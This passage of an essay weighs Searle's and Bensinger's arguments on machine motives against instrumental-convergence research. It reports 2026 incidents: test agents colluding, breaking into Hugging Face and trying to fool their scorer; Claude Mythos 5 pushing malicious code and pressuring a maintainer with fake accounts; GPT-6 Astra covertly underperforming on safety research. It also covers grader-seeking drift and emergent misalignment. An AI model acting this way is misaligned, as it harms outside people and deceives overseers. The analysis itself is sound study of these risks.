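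Suppose a machine must divide 10 units of a resource between x and y. People value both, but the designer rewards only x, so the machine scores highest with x = 10 and y = 0. If the value to people is x multiplied by y, this split is worth 0, while an equal split is worth 25, the maximum.

| What the machine does | x | y | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises x | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries to maximise x but stops searching at 7 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
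| Maximises x + 0.9y | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximises x multiplied by y to the power 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 24.9 |

The machine takes units from y only because x and y draw on the same 10 units, not out of malice. The weak optimiser does less damage than the perfect one, so a more capable machine is more dangerous when its objective is bad.

A slightly wrong objective can be disastrous or nearly harmless, depending on its form. If the objective adds x and y, the error makes each unit of x count for slightly more than a unit of y, so the machine puts all its resources into x. If it multiplies them, neither is worth anything without the other, and the same error barely changes the split. Russell's example shows how a catastrophe could happen without malice, but not how likely one is.

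### What remains of "not a real danger"

Searle anticipated part of this reply. In a passage that Hibbard quotes, he says that appropriate behaviour is enough for many purposes, and that nobody cares whether a computer that can fly an aeroplane or drive a car is conscious. He also finds it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human in sight. Given these concessions, his conclusion rules out very little, because a machine with no hatred of its own could still kill people.

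A defender of Searle might still argue that if a machine behaves as though it had motives only because people designed it that way, perhaps it can pursue only the aims they gave it. A person would then always have to supply any murderous aim.

The mathematician Olle Häggström answers this well in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?* He accepts the Chinese Room for the sake of argument and uses "z-desire" for whatever in a machine functions as a desire without conscious experience. Some chess programs adjust how they evaluate positions by playing many fast games against themselves. Such a program may come to rate positions with both rooks on the c-file more highly, although no programmer told it to, and it will then tend to move its rooks there. It has formed a new z-desire that serves its z-desire to win, and its lack of conscious experience makes no difference to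 the game. The example shows that machines can acquire aims nobody gave them, though this aim is far from a plan to wipe out humanity.

Häggström also notes Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Since people can form the desire to wipe out humanity, he argues, their duplicates could form the corresponding z-desire and act on it, so Searle must accept this or withdraw the admission. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a forum discussion begun by Forumite (2022), a reader quotes him as saying that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

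For this reply to work, "as if" goals must predict a machine's behaviour about as well as real goals predict a person's. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the corresponding question for beliefs. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, some probabilities and some decisions, and tried to explain them all with a single number representing how strongly the model believed something. For capable models, the number inferred from the probabilities predicted the decisions well, and the number inferred from the decisions also predicted the probabilities well. These predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and much less often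 for weaker models.

The number is useful whether or not the models experience anything, which supports Bensinger. But Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs in short decision problems, and the prompts often supplied the goal. They did not test whether a model has lasting goals of its own.

Consciousness might still affect behaviour in ways Bensinger underrates. He grants that an AI may need it to plan as well as people do, but says its only other obvious effect would be to oblige people to consider the machine's welfare. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes another effect. An AI that knew it was not conscious would have less reason to protect itself at people's expense, whereas one that thought it was conscious might decide, on utilitarian grounds, that its own welfare outweighed humanity's. This is a gap in Bensinger's account, but the danger comes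 from the AI's belief that it is conscious, which could be false. Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead also implies that a machine that cared nothing for itself might resist being switched off so that it could finish its task.

### From indifference to power-seeking

Russell's remark is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. Bensinger's scenario depends on this thesis at its last step, where a planner indifferent to people starts to treat them as resources or competition. Deep Blue doesn't support that step. It never acted to obtain more computers or stop anyone from switching it off, because its only moves were chess moves and it evaluated only the board. Within the game, it did win pieces and protect its king, which help with almost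 any plan. A machine with more options might do something similar in the world, but the analogy cannot show that it would.

The best-known objection is Pinker's comment on Edge.org that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He thought people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto it, when the urge to dominate is a product of natural selection in one species of primate. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* makes a similar point, that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in human evolution.

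Bensinger agrees with Pinker about final goals, as does Bostrom, whose "orthogonality thesis" holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But Bensinger replies that means vary less than ends. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It has no urge to dominate anyone, but more computers would let it calculate more digits, and people might get in its way. This is enough to answer Pinker because it gives a reason to seek power that has nothing to do with primates, though it leaves open how strong that reason would be.

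Several philosophers have since argued that the reason is weaker than Bostrom supposed, mainly because a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help with many aims, but most people sensibly don't try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. A robot that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources. Gallow then works out which choices become more likely if a superintelligence has random desires. The result is a bias towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's desires unchanged and having more choices later, but none towards survival or resources as such. Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute even the part about desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require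 an agent to preserve its goals.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help many agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents will pursue power.
- Many agents will pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Only the last describes a catastrophe, and it does not follow from the others. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same argument about survival. That survival is useful to an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, unless we also make assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight it gives each one.

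Mathematical results have a similar gap. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, an agent does better by keeping its options open. Shutdown removes those options, so most such agents would avoid it. Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same theorem implies that most agents would choose to go there. If that is right, Dreamland is an easy fix for the danger. But if clever agents would stay out because they see that its states are all much alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

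Thorstad also doubts that a capable language model would misread its instructions as badly as Russell's machine does. He asked GPT-4o what it would do as a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. In the earlier example's terms, the model knows that people value y. But a system can know what people value without acting on it, and one answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what it would do with real power.

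The best recent defence of Bostrom's thesis is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which models an agent moving through a tree of decisions and chance events. Tarsney gives the agent random goals, to represent an observer's ignorance of them, and finds that power is a convergent goal in a limited sense. Often nobody can say which option offers more power without knowing what the agent wants. The prediction that the agent will seek power is more reliable when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. This supports Bostrom's thesis in the situation he had in mind. But the result assumes that the agent's goals are effectively random, whereas developers try to train their systems to care about people. Tarsney considers it unclear how difficult that will be.

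This criticism is a more serious problem for Bensinger's argument than anything in Searle's review. His claim that a powerful planner would probably treat people as resources or competition needs more support than he gives it, because it depends on how far the system's goals include people's welfare and on how much power the system could get. The criticism doesn't affect his claim that a machine can be dangerous without malice.

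### Whether language models have beliefs and desires

Searle's second step, that real motives require consciousness, was a minority concern in AI research in 2014. Philosophers now debate it with reference to existing AI systems. One popular theory, which doesn't mention experience, defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares a range of such theories and finds that, under almost all of them, language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs and desires.

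Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious about desires. They consider it an open question whether language models are disposed to act stably enough to have desires and intentions. They do think the models represent the world. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. From the activity inside the network, the researchers could read off whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that such internal states help cause a model's outputs.

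The Othello result is awkward for Searle because the model's internal state affects its next move whether or not anybody interprets it. He could reply that the state represents a board only because an observer describes it that way. Goldstein and Levinstein do not refute that reply, since they concentrate on theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes and set aside those that make it depend on experience.

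Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that current language models are full cognitive agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, as Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne report. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the opposite idea, that a model is a cultural technology like a printing press and its text gets its meaning from what people wrote. They defend this idea against the objection that models produce new sentences, but find it harder to explain on this view how a model could use a new name to refer to a new thing.

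If desires don't require consciousness, Searle's second step is false and his argument fails even on his own description of the danger. If they do, Bensinger's reply still stands, because it doesn't rely on machines having desires in that sense. The answer would matter more to people who test AI systems. Bensinger thought words like "belief" were inessential and that anyone could replace them with a paraphrase. But a tester who wants to tell a lie from a mistake has to know what the system took to be true, and Smolin and Wilder note that existing ways of defining and measuring deception presuppose beliefs.

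## Volition in practice: what AI systems have done since

In 2015, Bensinger's examples of harm without malice were a chess computer and a trading firm's faulty code. Better examples came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents built on language models attacked real companies and real people during tests. Investigators could read the reasoning the agents had written down before they acted. That reasoning is useful evidence about motives, though a model's stated reason may not be what produced the act. Bensinger's argument depends on the harm occurring without malice. His version of Bostrom's scenario also involves a planner indifferent to people, which the agents only partly resemble.

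### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data using one specified flaw. The task was unintentionally impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the target programs.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer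 worked, rather than stealing answers. The agents expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify any that had cheated, so they wanted to find out how to fool it.

The investigators examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and listed every reason each one gave:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
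| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include hostility to Hugging Face. This is what Bensinger said could happen, and it is much closer to Bostrom's scenario than Knight Capital was, because the agents planned over several days and changed their approach when something failed. Many sought credentials and infrastructure without a clear idea of how these would help, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. They did not need the dexterous hands on Brooks's list, because software tools were enough.

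The agents wrongly thought OpenAI had set the scorer to read their records. They could have earned full marks by submitting data they had already worked out. Despite this basic misunderstanding of their own test, they broke into a company. Knight Capital's algorithms could not illustrate this mixture of error and competence.

In other ways the agents were unlike the planner Bensinger described. Some gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the rest. One agreed to end its run early, with a very large budget left, when others pressed it to. Another hesitated and then went ahead because "continuity and fairness says go". Many of these volunteers believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose. Even so, the behaviour fits badly with the idea that a capable agent will protect its own operation. One researcher told the investigators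 that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which might explain it.

The agents also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what an agent did. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

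These findings about motive are uncertain and may make the agents look better than they should. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They had no time to carefully check how it sorted the agents' reasons, and they warn that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

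### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered a similar incident on 28 July. It had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst of them, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt did no real-world harm.

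Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it had only been misinformed, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into that summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

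After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But its attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

This result further weakens GPT-4o's reassuring answer to Thorstad as evidence, because a model's answer to a question about harm can be a poor guide to what it does in the middle of a difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The exception, a newer Anthropic model called Opus 5.5, may have held back partly because it suspected a test of its alignment (its tendency to act as its developers intend). The replays also have a weakness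 as evidence, because they really were simulations and a model that noticed this would have been right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison for that reason.

Mythos 5 showed no sign of wishing the maintainer ill. He was an obstacle to a task, as he would have been to Bensinger's planner, and the models that attacked often did so without considering possible harm. In 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model, they did reason explicitly about harm, and this reasoning is harder to reconcile with Bensinger's 2015 account. Mythos 5, for instance, concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and call this "motivated reasoning". A planner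 that cared nothing for people would have no need to argue that its victim was fake, so these arguments suggest that training had given the model some inhibition about harming people, which it then reasoned its way around. They might also be just a habit of phrasing learned from human writers.

### Learning to please a grader

The way developers train models may help explain why the agents at OpenAI devoted so much effort to a scorer. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on a grader's score, so a model could learn to seek the score instead of what it was supposed to measure.

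Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

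Russell had worried about designers who write down the wrong objective. In this study, a model drifted towards an objective that nobody had written down. That makes Russell's problem harder, because checking the instructions would not reveal the objective. The study doesn't establish that the Hugging Face agents learned to focus on scorers this way. Those agents ran on other models, and Højmark and colleagues created the conflict between grader and user artificially.

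### What models learn from human writing

Bensinger wrote that advanced AI need not become human-like, just as a jet is not like a bird. He therefore thought it unhelpful to estimate the risk by asking how common antisocial behaviour is among people, or how well intelligence correlates with virtue. But language models first learn to predict vast quantities of human writing, including propaganda, confessions and stories about murderous robots, so they learn to write text that is hostile towards people, among other things. Developers then train them to behave like a helpful assistant.

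Misaligned behavior can appear unexpectedly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model wrote that AIs should enslave humans and gave users dangerous advice. In a control experiment, the training examples contained equally flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples did not turn hostile. The misalignment seems to have come more from what hiding the flaws implied about the assistant than from the flaws themselves.

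Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that helped produce the hostile answers. The pattern was strongest when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour.

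Emergent misalignment is closer to the Hollywood version of AI risk than anything Bensinger thought worth discussing. A model says that humans should be slaves, though nobody told it to say so. Unlike in the films, the hostility came from a small amount of narrow training rather than from growing intelligence, and it appeared even in models far too small to be dangerous. Betley and colleagues also did not find a model that carried out a plan against anyone. But if training can make a model act like a villain from the text it learned from, human psychology is a better starting point for thinking about AI than Bensinger allowed.

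OpenAI described a subtler human-like fault in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when presented as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed, and many of the tasks might trouble a person too, such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI says that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. GPT-6 Astra instead did the work badly without saying so, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

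A reluctant employee might do the same, and neither malice nor indifference describes the behaviour very well. If safety research suffers, the harm would come from something that works like a scruple. However, OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and its association with ethical doubts does not show that the doubts caused it.

Bensinger had said that nobody knew whether the first AGI would have human-style cognition, so these results don't contradict him. They make it more likely that an AGI developed from language models would behave in recognisably human ways, at least some of the time. They don't settle how it would think, because a model might produce a human-like excuse by a process with little in common with a human mind. Some of what the agents did also has no human counterpart. One agent introduced itself to an exact duplicate that had the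 same task but much less of its budget left, and received the duplicate's notes so that it could carry on the work.

The results don't settle whether any of these systems is conscious, either. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the others' messages, but excited people write that way, so a model trained on their writing might do the same without feeling anything. Searle could accept that every incident here happened and still deny that the systems had real motives.

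### The sceptical reading and the test conditions

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, thinks the Hugging Face incident mainly shows "bad engineering practices". Brooks had cited him in 2014 as a sober voice who put a full understanding of the brain decades or centuries away. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the newspaper Libération, Jordan says that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how bad they could get. He accuses OpenAI of running stupid experiments that let agents do as they liked and encouraged them to do so. He calls it science fiction to conclude that the agents are self-aware and looking for a way to destroy humanity.

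The record supports him on the engineering. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 26 June some gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system. OpenAI paused some tests after an outage in early July, made changes, and restarted on 7 July. The break-in followed within days. His claim that OpenAI encouraged the behaviour is weaker, because the instructions restricted each agent to one specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them joined in knowing that the attack was out of scope.

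Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he tells the editor of Quillette that it is "complete and absolute nonsense" to fear that AI will come alive, realise that people are exploiting it and wipe them out. He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but not bite, but he regards agents as a different matter. He also worries about cybersecurity and who is liable when a product does damage.

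Kaplan and Jordan most firmly reject the story that Bensinger called a misreading of Bostrom in 2015. The investigators did not allege self-awareness or hatred of humanity either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three who went to OpenAI, nevertheless called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. Her alarm is compatible with Jordan's contempt for the engineering, since a company that cannot contain non-malicious agents has a problem whatever those agents are like inside.

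The test conditions are a better reason for restraint. Both incidents happened in hacking exercises with safety filters off, and about 95% of the Hugging Face agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Ordinary users get models with those filters on and seldom ask them to break into anything. After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) lists four, all from hacking tests in which the model had been wrongly told that it had no internet access. The search found nothing else as severe, but it did not cover the AISI incident. Much of the material also came from Anthropic's own testing and training, so the search does not show how often such cases occur in everyday use.

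Still, the missing filters don't explain everything. The filters are meant to block dangerous hacking, so removing them allows a model to attack but doesn't give it a reason to. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research is also harder to attribute to a hacking exercise, because it appeared in coding tasks where the model only had to complete the assigned work.
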